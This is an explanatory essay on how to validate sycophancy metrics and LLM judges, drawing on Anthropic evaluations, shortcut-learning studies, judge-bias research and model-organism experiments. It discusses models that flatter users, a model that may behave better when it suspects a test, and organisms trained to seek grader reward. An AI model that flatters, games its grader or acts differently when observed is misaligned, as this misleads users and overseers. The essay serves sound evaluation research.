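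For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept praise in proportion to merit, and was frank. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on scenarios based on the ways users put pressure on Claude in relationship conversations. Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

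To compare the models, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, gave the new model the first part of each with the earlier model's replies presented as its own, and graded what it wrote next. This avoids several common problems in comparing releases, because the topics come from real users, the models continue from the same text, and the grader applies the same criteria to each.

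But the way Anthropic selected the conversations may favour newer models. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in 10% of all conversations, but not in the same ones. If researchers collect conversations in which the older model failed and run both models on them, the older model will do badly again, while the newer one may fail only about 10% of the time. The newer model would look much better although the two are equally sycophantic overall. How much this affected the comparison with Opus 4.6 depends on which earlier models the conversations came from. A random sample of conversations would avoid the problem but would contain fewer difficult cases.

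The test also does not control for style. Opus 4.7 may agree with users less, or it may agree as often but in less warm language that the grader scores as less sycophantic. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand, which offers some protection. The improvement also extended to subjects other than relationships. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the training scenarios, but a general change of tone would also have affected those subjects. Anthropic points out that many things change between generations, and it does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

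Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, gives a reason to take tone seriously. The tests included about 1,450 scenarios, each run twice. One model played the user and anyone else involved, and another judged the transcripts. Sonnet 5 showed less sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6, with sycophancy defined as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. But it scored worse on Anthropic's "wet blanket" measure, which covers a tone that is too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, and showed no improvement in warmth.

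Anthropic says that the worse tone may be linked to the improvement on sycophancy, which could happen in at least two ways. Training against sycophancy might have made the model less flattering and also more discouraging, in which case the sycophancy score is correct and the tone is a side effect. Or the judge might give lower sycophancy scores to anything that sounds discouraging, which would make part of the improvement an artefact. The two averages are consistent with either explanation. Anthropic could look at cases in which the user's idea was good, because a model that praised less regardless of merit would be no more accurate on those.

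Changing the investigator model is another source of irrelevant variation. According to the system card, Anthropic had recently made such a change and judged that the new results could not be compared with earlier ones for Claude Mythos 5. It could not retest Mythos 5 in time, so it left that model out of the comparison. A team that took old scores from one report and new scores from another could easily overlook such a change and mistake its effect for a difference between older and newer models.

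Even with the same investigator for every release, the conversations can differ because the investigator reacts to what the model says. A model that pushes back early may face a different conversation from one that agrees. Sonnet 5 also remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It did so to a nontrivial degree in about 6% of transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, that could account for part of the gap.

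Two tests of the same trait can also give conflicting results for the same releases. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations. It then had the three newer models continue a broad set of real conversations with earlier Claude models, some of which may already have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%.

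On the first test, all three models seemed to have nearly solved the problem. On the second, even the best model usually failed to correct itself, and the largest did worst. Anthropic attributes this to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, sometimes more than users liked, and had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. The tests also measure different things, and it may be easier for a model to avoid flattery from the start than to reverse a position it seems to have taken already. Either way, the ranking of the models depends on the test, and the successful comparison with Opus 4.1 did not reveal this.

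Comparing two versions of one model can be more informative than comparing distant generations. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and soon withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations, especially those of behaviour, had "generally looked good" before the release. Small-scale trials with users had also seemed favourable. The evaluations therefore did not detect a difference that users noticed quickly.

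These two versions make unusually good known groups for a sycophancy metric. The evidence that they differ comes from user complaints and the developer's own decision, not from a classifier's scores. The versions were probably also much closer in response length, format and ability than GPT-4 and GPT-5 are, so a classifier could rely less on style drift to separate them. One pair from one developer would not be enough to validate the classifier, and the update could also have changed the model's tone in other ways. But a team with access to both versions would learn more from this pair than from another few thousand responses by models released years apart.

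## Classifiers that learned a shortcut

Unlike the two GPT-4o versions, most groups differ in many ways at once, so a classifier can separate them by whichever difference is easiest to detect. Researchers in medicine and language processing have found several classifiers that did this and still scored well on the usual tests.

### How a shortcut arises

Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The classifier can learn to use any feature that predicts the labels, even if that feature isn't what the labels describe. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

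One demonstration of the problem used a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

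At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the right answer on new pictures from the same source, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network uses. The standard practice of testing on a random held-back part of the data catches a classifier that has memorised individual examples, but not one that uses a shortcut, because the shortcut works just as well on the held-back examples. Collecting more data of the same kind rarely helps either, because the shortcut is usually present in the new data too.

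Geirhos and colleagues add that, under the most common training objective, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If bullet points are enough to separate the sycophancy team's examples, the classifier may learn nothing about flattery.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on new images from both places and from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Someone who knew only which of these two sources an image came from could therefore predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

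A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but cropping it out would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because it is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia. The results within each hospital are more informative. The AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, about the same as for networks trained on one hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750). Training on both hospitals hardly improved the ranking of patients within either one. Comparisons between patients at different hospitals, where recognising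 the hospital helped a lot, did much to raise the overall AUC to 0.931.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5% in every set, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
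| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the diagnosis rates differed between the two training hospitals, the better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, and the better the network did on new images from those hospitals. In Indiana, networks trained with unequal rates did worse than the one trained with equal rates. A team that chose the network with the highest AUC on the training hospitals would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

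Using data from a single source only partly protects against shortcuts. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

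### COVID-19 images from separate sources

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes the closest match to a comparison of old and new releases. Images of the new disease were scarce, so developers of COVID-19 classifiers had often taken positive cases from one dataset and negative cases from another. Every difference between the two datasets then predicted the diagnosis. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding", according to the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021).

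Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and colleagues built a COVID-19 detection model representative of those in dozens of studies, then made small changes to it and audited hundreds of versions. The models did well on held-back images from the original datasets, but the Allen School says their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. Maps of which parts of each image influenced the models highlighted text markers and image corners as well as, and sometimes instead of, the lungs.

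Methods for weakening a shortcut need exceptions to it in the training data, such as positive cases from the mostly negative source. Janizek notes that these methods fail when the association is perfect. If the sycophancy team labels every 2024 response "sycophantic" and every 2026 response "not sycophantic", it has no exceptions. It could add some by including responses from blunt 2024 models and flattering 2026 models.

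More careful data collection may also help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut in a dataset. They detected that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but detected no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain kinds of shortcut that the networks were not built to detect.

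### Answers that half the question gives away

Text classifiers have the same weakness. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers built large datasets for this task by showing paid workers a first sentence and asking them to write a second sentence of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It was right 67% of the time on the SNLI dataset and about 53% of the time on MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label would have scored 34% and 35% respectively. The classifier could not have compared the two sentences, so it must have relied on patterns in how the workers wrote. Workers often used "nobody" or "never" to contradict a sentence,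 and they tended to write longer sentences, with added details, when they wanted something that might or might not be true.

The researchers then divided the test questions into easy ones, which this classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three published systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard questions may be difficult for other reasons, so the shortcut needn't explain the whole gap. The system still scored far above chance on the hard questions, so it had also learned something about inference.

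In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems relied on a shortcut, judging that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples fitted this rule and only 261 contradicted it. To test for the shortcut, the team generated 30,000 sentence pairs, half of them counterexamples to this rule or a narrower version of it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

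All four systems did well on the standard test, but they mostly scored below 10% on pairs that broke the rule, although guessing would score 50%. BERT, then a leading language model, misclassified every pair that swapped subject and object. People recruited online were about as accurate on pairs that broke the rule (77%) as on pairs that followed it (75%), so difficult sentences alone don't explain the systems' failure.

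Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data largely repaired the fault. BERT's score on the standard test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so anyone looking at that test alone would hardly have noticed the fault or the repair. The repair was also incomplete, since BERT still failed on some types of sentence when McCoy and colleagues left them out of the added examples.

Shortcuts also appear in examples that language models write. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that saw only the second sentence again predicted the label well. Those trained on one model's examples did much better on another model's examples than on SNLI, which suggests that different models' examples contain similar cues. If the sycophancy team has one model write its training examples and another write its test examples, the same shortcut may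 work on both.

### Biases of LLM judges

An LLM judge differs from these classifiers because the team gives it instructions instead of training it on labelled examples. But the judge's own training may have led it to associate surface features with the trait.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as judges of which of two responses was safer. One test paired each response with a copy that differed only in an added feature, such as an opening apology. Any harmful content remained, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the copy with the apology. The copy's net win rate, the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost, was 97%. With Cohere's Command R as the judge, the rate was −49%, and with the larger Command R Plus it was −2%.

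The apology has a larger effect in these near-identical pairs than in ordinary comparisons. When the researchers compared responses from two different models and added the apology to one model's responses, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts moved by 15 percentage points in that model's favour, which is still enough to change which of two similar models looks safer.

A judge can agree with human raters and still rely on a shortcut. If 80% of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology and few of the unsafe ones do, a judge that checks only for apologies will agree with human raters most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges in closer agreement with people were not consistently more robust.

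Evidence on length bias is mixed. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword responses at greater length without changing their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) padded answers with harmless filler and measured a bias of 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias varies by model family, so a correction developed for one developer's judge may not suit another's. It also reports a formatting bias of 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, which could put models that use less markdown at a disadvantage.

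Stronger judges are usually less biased, but they are still biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for 12 biases and finds that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7, a newer model, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order of the two answers. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. For Qwen3-1.7B, a majority vote of five runs raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different judges were more robust in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, though an added apology still affected them.

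There is less evidence on confident tone. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added fake citations, which make a response seem authoritative. About half the judges gave the response a lower score as a result, and the other judges' scores hardly changed. A bias towards confidence would matter for measuring sycophancy because newer models have a more argumentative style.

### Whether a judge's own era affects its scores

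The clearest evidence comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), which had older and newer versions of the same judge score a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. Any consistent difference in scores therefore came from the judge. The table gives the change in average score in standard deviations, first for 48 reference proposals and then for a larger pool.

| Change of judge | Reference proposals | Larger pool |
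|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |
| DeepSeek flash to pro | 0.42 more lenient | not tested |

A judge's version therefore affects its scores, but newer judges are not consistently stricter or more lenient. The DeepSeek change is weaker evidence about the effect of a judge's age because it was to a different tier of model. Giving the older and newer versions the same background facts did little to reduce the gap between their scores, so the gap was not simply due to the newer judges having more background information.

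If one judge scores the responses from both eras, a constant shift in its scores cancels out when the team subtracts one average from the other, but some of the shifts were not constant. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher. Its scores would therefore show a larger gap between a weak group and a strong group for the same proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, so its scores would show almost no gap.

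Newer versions of a model may also react differently to the same style. When Zhang and Yang attached defect lists from other proposals to sound ones, the authoritative-looking but irrelevant criticisms lowered the older Qwen's scores by 0.95 points and the newer one's by 0.30.

The experiment tested judgements of soundness in research proposals and did not compare responses from older and newer models, so it does not show that judges favour writing from their own era. There is reason to suspect they do, since Zhang and Yang cite earlier work by Dawei Li and colleagues which found that judges can favour output from related models. For example, a Gemini judge scoring several generations of Gemini may be more closely related to some than to others.

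The team could test for this by having a 2024 judge and a 2026 judge score the same responses. Suppose they give these average sycophancy scores:

| Judge | 2024 responses | 2026 responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 judge | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 2026 judge | 66 | 46 | 20 |

A judge that was merely stricter would move both averages equally and leave the gap at 6. The other 14 points depend on which judge scored which responses. The newer judge might be better at detecting flattery, or it might score prose from its own era as less sycophantic. Human ratings of a sample from each era could help decide between these explanations.

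A fixed judge can come to agree less with people because the cases it scores have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". A judge prompt that the team refined on 2024 responses might work less well on those from 2026, so the team should check agreement with people separately for each era.

### Training on era labels or trait labels

Suppose the team trains its classifier to tell 2024 responses from 2026 responses and calls the output a sycophancy score. Every difference between the eras then helps to predict the label. Say that sycophancy differs by 1 standard deviation between the eras and ten stylistic habits each differ by 2, and that all eleven vary independently within an era. The weighted sum that best separates the eras gives each feature a weight proportional to its difference, so

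d = √(1² + 10 × 2²) = √41 ≈ 6.4

correlation with sycophancy within an era = 1/√41 ≈ 0.16

The classifier's AUC is almost exactly 1, but its score is of very little use for telling which of two models from the same era is more sycophantic. A perfect measure of sycophancy would have a d of only 1 and an AUC of 0.76, so the training favours the worse measure. Testing the classifier on releases it was not trained on would not expose the problem if models across a whole era share the habits.

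The risk is smaller if people label individual responses as sycophantic or not, and the team uses the eras only as a check. A stylistic habit can then produce a false pass only if it predicted the label in the training data and also changed in the right direction between the eras, whereas with era labels any change between the eras is enough. Both conditions could easily hold, for example if sycophantic responses in the training data tended to be long and newer models write shorter ones. But the training did not guarantee a pass, so a pass is at least some evidence. Similarly, a pass by an LLM judge is some evidence, since nobody trained it to separate the eras.

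Trait labels lose much of this advantage if the training responses come from several eras and most of the sycophantic ones date from 2024. The release date then predicts the label, just as the hospital predicted pneumonia. The team can make the proportion of sycophantic responses the same in each era, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia cases across hospitals in their balanced set, and report accuracy within each era instead of overall.

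### When a surface cue belongs to the trait

One objection is that some surface features are part of what the team wants to measure. A classifier that ignored "brilliant" and "what a wonderful question" would miss much flattery. Geirhos and colleagues accept that what counts as the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

Gururangan and colleagues likewise note that many of their easy questions contain real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". A system trained without these questions might not learn such inferences. Deleting examples can also create new shortcuts. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains the word "no", that word becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such cues across the labels instead of removing them.

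The team can decide whether a cue is legitimate by defining sycophancy and asking whether adding only that cue would make a response more sycophantic under the definition. Changing a paragraph into bullet points wouldn't, but adding "this is one of the best poems I have read" to a response about a mediocre poem would if the definition includes excessive praise. The same test works for a safety judge, which should ignore an apology in front of harmful instructions because the apology doesn't make them safer.

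Praise that is sycophantic about a weak poem might be fair comment on an excellent one. Like contradiction, sycophancy often depends on how two texts are related, here the user's message and the model's response. The team can borrow Gururangan and colleagues' method and train a simple classifier on the responses alone. If it predicts the labels almost as well as the full classifier does, the full classifier may be detecting compliments, whether or not the user deserved them. Some responses are obviously sycophantic even without the user's message, so the team should expect the simple classifier to do better than chance.

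A cue can also be reliable in many places without being part of the trait. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tubes may work in many hospitals, but would miss the condition in an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department. For sycophancy, the phrase "you're right, I apologise" could be a similar cue, because it often appears when a model gives way to a user who is wrong. A classifier that relied on it might work for several developers' models, but it would miss a model that gives way without apologising and wrongly flag one that apologises for a real mistake.

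## Models built to have the trait

The team can make models that differ in sycophancy instead of looking for existing ones. A model organism is a language model that researchers have trained or prompted to show a chosen trait. The simplest kind is an ordinary model with an added system prompt, such as an instruction to praise whatever the user writes. The comparison group is the same model without the instruction. Both versions have the same developer, release date and training, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores.

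The team can also more easily justify its belief that the groups differ, because it knows what it asked for and can read some answers to check that the model complied. It doesn't have to rely on complaints or announcements. But an instruction to flatter may also change the length, punctuation and formatting of the answers. Using a model organism therefore rules out era as an explanation for a difference in scores, but the difference could still come from style.

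### Bloom's ten quirks

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that builds a test from a written description of a behaviour. Language models generate the scenarios and play the user, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main measure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

Nobody knows how often an ordinary model really shows a given behaviour, so Gupta and colleagues used model organisms to check the tool. They wrote ten system prompts, each giving Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 a different quirk. For each quirk, they ran 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with the unprompted one. They hid the system prompt from the simulated user and the judge to keep the scoring blind.

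Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks, which is good evidence that its way of building tests usually works. But each quirk had its own metric, so the evidence for any one metric is a single comparison on one base model.

The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the unprompted model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one, so there was no gap to detect. They could not have learned this from the scores alone, because a metric that scored everything high on self-promotion would have produced the same result.

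A team that compares a model organism with a baseline assumes that the baseline mostly lacks the trait. That assumption is risky for sycophancy, which developers' own tests find in ordinary models. The team could add a third version instructed not to flatter. If the baseline and the flattering version score alike but the third version scores much lower, the metric does respond to the instructions and the baseline was probably already sycophantic.

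A test can also fail because of the conversations. Gupta and colleagues tried four models as the simulated user. With GPT-5 in that role, the average gap for a quirk called "increasing pep" was about one point, compared with about six for the others. The judge was the same each time, so a team that had tried only GPT-5 might have blamed the judge for a fault in the conversations.

The researchers also compared judge models' scores with human labels on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the labels, but this probably overstates the agreement because the researchers had refined the judging instructions partly on that model's mistakes. It agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores. Models built to have the trait and their baselines will often fall at those extremes, so separating them is little evidence that the metric works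 in the middle of the scale, where many ordinary models may lie.

### Five versions of one model

A test with several purpose-built models can show more than whether a score rises when the trait is present. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, made five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check an instrument that measures emotional support. Each version had ten conversations with a user played by GPT-5.5, on subjects such as grief and burnout. A judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions. The table gives the scores for one dimension, how accurately the model names what the user is feeling.

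| Version | What its prompt asked for | Score for reflecting feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Good performance on every dimension | 9.4 |
| Sycophantic | Constant agreement and advice, with exclamation marks | 8.5 |
| Advice-pusher | A numbered list of steps in every reply | 5.4 |
| Flat | Encyclopaedic information in bullet points, with no empathy | 2.4 |
| Refusing | The same three-sentence referral to crisis services every time | 1.2 |

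The ideal version came first on all seven dimensions. Huang and colleagues call this nearly tautological, because its prompt told it to do well on all of them. They put more weight on 16 predictions about which of two versions would score higher on a given dimension, and 13 of these held. For example, on "advice restraint" (listening to someone who wants to be heard instead of offering solutions), the advice-pusher scored 2.4 and the ideal version scored 9.7. The flat version scored 2.4 for reflecting feelings but 8.5 for safety, so the judge was not just giving each version one overall mark.

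All three failed predictions concerned the refusing version. It never gave advice of its own, yet it scored only 2.0 for advice restraint. It named crisis services in every reply, but its safety score of 2.1 was the lowest of the five. Huang and colleagues explain that the scoring instructions penalise a referral so quick that it seems like deflection. They count the failures as a good sign because the instrument distinguished warm restraint from a brush-off.

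This explanation is reasonable for safety, where the scoring instructions mention such referrals. It is less convincing for advice restraint, since the judge would have to treat a referral as a solution. A judge that marked down repeated template replies would also have produced these scores. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not register the predictions before collecting the data. If failed predictions also count in favour of the instrument, the test could hardly have counted against it. It would be fairer to report 13 out of 16 and test the explanation separately, for instance with a version that declines to advise, but warmly and in varied words.

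The paper gives too little attention to the sycophantic version's score of 7.0 for advice restraint, since that version's prompt called for advice on every turn. The score is below the ideal version's 9.7, so a prediction about order alone would succeed, but it is far above the advice-pusher's 2.4. Either the model did not follow its prompt or the judge overlooks advice when it comes with enthusiasm. A prediction about the size of the gap would have exposed the problem.

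The prompts also dictated style, so a program that detected only style could have produced some of the 13 successes, even though every version used the same model. A program that only counted numbered lists would have ranked the advice-pusher below the ideal version on advice restraint, and one that penalised bullet points would have ranked the flat version low on reflecting feelings.

### From the five versions to 49 models

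Huang and colleagues then applied the instrument to 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months. Advice restraint fell by more than a point in only one of 26 comparisons between neighbouring generations, with GPT-5 scoring 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). The average over all nine dimensions used in this part of the study fell by only 0.32, so an overall score would have largely hidden the change.

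A team that assumed newer models were better at emotional support, and used release dates as its known groups, would have counted the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 results against the metric. A cruder measure, the fraction of turns offering unsolicited advice, provides some separate evidence that the two models differ. It was about 1.9 times as high for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.1. Across a wider set of 50 models, its correlation with advice restraint was −0.34, which is weak but in the expected direction.

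The researchers reran the scenarios with an added instruction to reflect and validate rather than advise, unless the user asked for advice. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. GPT-4.1's score rose by only 0.75, which could be chance. The instruction changed GPT-5's score more than the change of generation had, without any retraining.

Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 could still listen but did not do so by default. That is plausible, though a model that stops giving advice probably also writes fewer lists, and the judge's scores may partly reflect that change. When judges from two other developers scored the same conversations, the gains were 1.67 and 1.50 points. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

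The choice of judge can also distort a comparison between model generations. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.42 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 on advice restraint. The gain was 1.00 with GPT-5.4 as judge and 0.38 with GLM-5.

To see whether a judge's age mattered, Huang and colleagues had five OpenAI models, released between April 2024 and April 2025, rescore 30 conversations. The older judges' correlations with the main judge ranged from 0.37 to 0.62. The researchers argue that agreement depended on how capable a judge was, not when it came out. But GPT-4.1, the newest of the five, agreed most closely with the main judge, so this sample can't really separate age from capability. Agreement on a mixture of conversations also doesn't show that an older judge would find the same gap between two generations.

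Agreement with people was weaker. The comparison used ESConv, a public collection of support conversations between people, 65 of which had usable ratings from the participants. The instrument's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with supporters' ratings of how relevant their own replies were, but only 0.17 with help-seekers' ratings of the supporter's empathy and 0.06 with how far help-seekers' distress fell. A statistic that handles tied ratings more cautiously reduces the 0.40 to 0.15.

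Huang and colleagues admit that their checks do not replace a study in which people score conversations on the same dimensions. They note that human raters seldom agree closely about such conversations, and that most of the ESConv ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes a high correlation hard to get. Even so, the best correlation comes from supporters rating themselves. Four LLM judges agreed with one another at 0.62 to 0.85 on 74 conversations of the same kind. The judges may all detect good support better than the participants did, or they may share ideas about what good support looks like in writing.

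### Identifying what a model was trained to please

A metric that separates an organism from its baseline may be responding to some effect of the instruction or training other than the trait. Researchers can make the test harder by building several organisms the same way, each with a different target, and checking whether the metric identifies the right target for each. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

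They wanted to measure reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Their method fine-tunes two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculate

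gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A model that habitually uses comprehensions, whatever anyone prefers, uses them equally in both conditions and has a gap of zero. Each model therefore serves as its own control for style.

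To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the original model to serve that party in tasks where the three parties' preferences conflicted, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to remove any sign of the instruction, and fine-tuned a copy on the results.

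A simpler version of the measure failed on these organisms. It used documents about one authority at a time and recorded how far the model's coding style shifted. The shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described. For example, the organism trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and used comprehensions.

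A comparison with an unmodified model might not have revealed this fault. The grader-pleasing organism could have responded strongly to documents about the grader, as expected, and the researchers would have had no reason to try documents about anyone else. They found the fault by checking whether each organism responded more to its own target than to the other targets.

The contrastive version did much better. Højmark and colleagues compared each organism's target with three rivals, including EU law as a control, on four sets of coding tasks. Of the 36 resulting average gaps, 33 favoured the right target. For comprehensions in short Python problems, the grader-pleasing organism's gap against users was 81 percentage points.

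In the three exceptions, the user-pleasing organism leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the organism than to the measure. The unmodified model already favoured the grader, and training had moved the organism towards users but not fully overcome that preference. Like Huang and colleagues, they are explaining a failure after the fact, but with better support, because separate tests of the organisms' stated and actual preferences had shown that the user-pleasing one had learned its role least well. Small gaps still call for caution, because someone who didn't know how this organism was trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion on three of the four sets of tasks.

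### Marks left by training

Fine-tuning can install a trait more deeply than a prompt can, but it can also change the model in unrelated ways. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured these changes by testing whether an LLM judge could tell a fine-tuned model from its base model on questions unrelated to the trait. Both models solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge saw a few labelled pairs of solutions, then had to say which model had written each of 100 new ones. The researchers used only problems that both models had answered correctly, so that the judge could not rely on mistakes.

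One set of organisms came from a public release. Its creators had trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to use a hidden rule to decide whether to recommend buying a car. That task is unrelated to school mathematics, so if training had changed only the intended behaviour, the judge should have been right about half the time.

| How the organism was trained | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Released version, trained to reproduce the chosen answers | 76–78% |
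| Retrained to prefer the chosen answer over an alternative | 53–58% |
| Released version with ordinary chat data mixed in | 97–99% |
| Released version with web text mixed in | 96–98% |

A sycophancy metric could separate a model organism from its baseline without detecting any sycophancy, because training can leave other marks on the model. The retrained organisms followed the same rules as the released ones but were much harder to recognise, so the released organisms' marks came largely from how they were trained. The released organisms had also lost some general ability, scoring about 14% below the base model on a test of chat quality. This could affect a metric that responds to clumsy or incoherent answers.

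Mixing in ordinary data made the organism easier to recognise here, although researchers sometimes do this to keep an organism normal. Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in a second set of organisms, built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to show biases in medical questions. Bullet points appeared in about 1.5% of the base model's mathematics solutions and 11.1% of those from organisms trained with one collection of chat data. A collection with terser answers instead halved the number of lines in the solutions. Models trained only on chat data, without the medical bias, were about as recognisable as organisms with both.

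That last comparison suggests a better baseline for the sycophancy team than the untouched model. The team could train a second copy on non-sycophantic answers to the same prompts, similar in length and format. Both copies would then share most of the other effects of training, so a difference in their scores would be better evidence about sycophancy.

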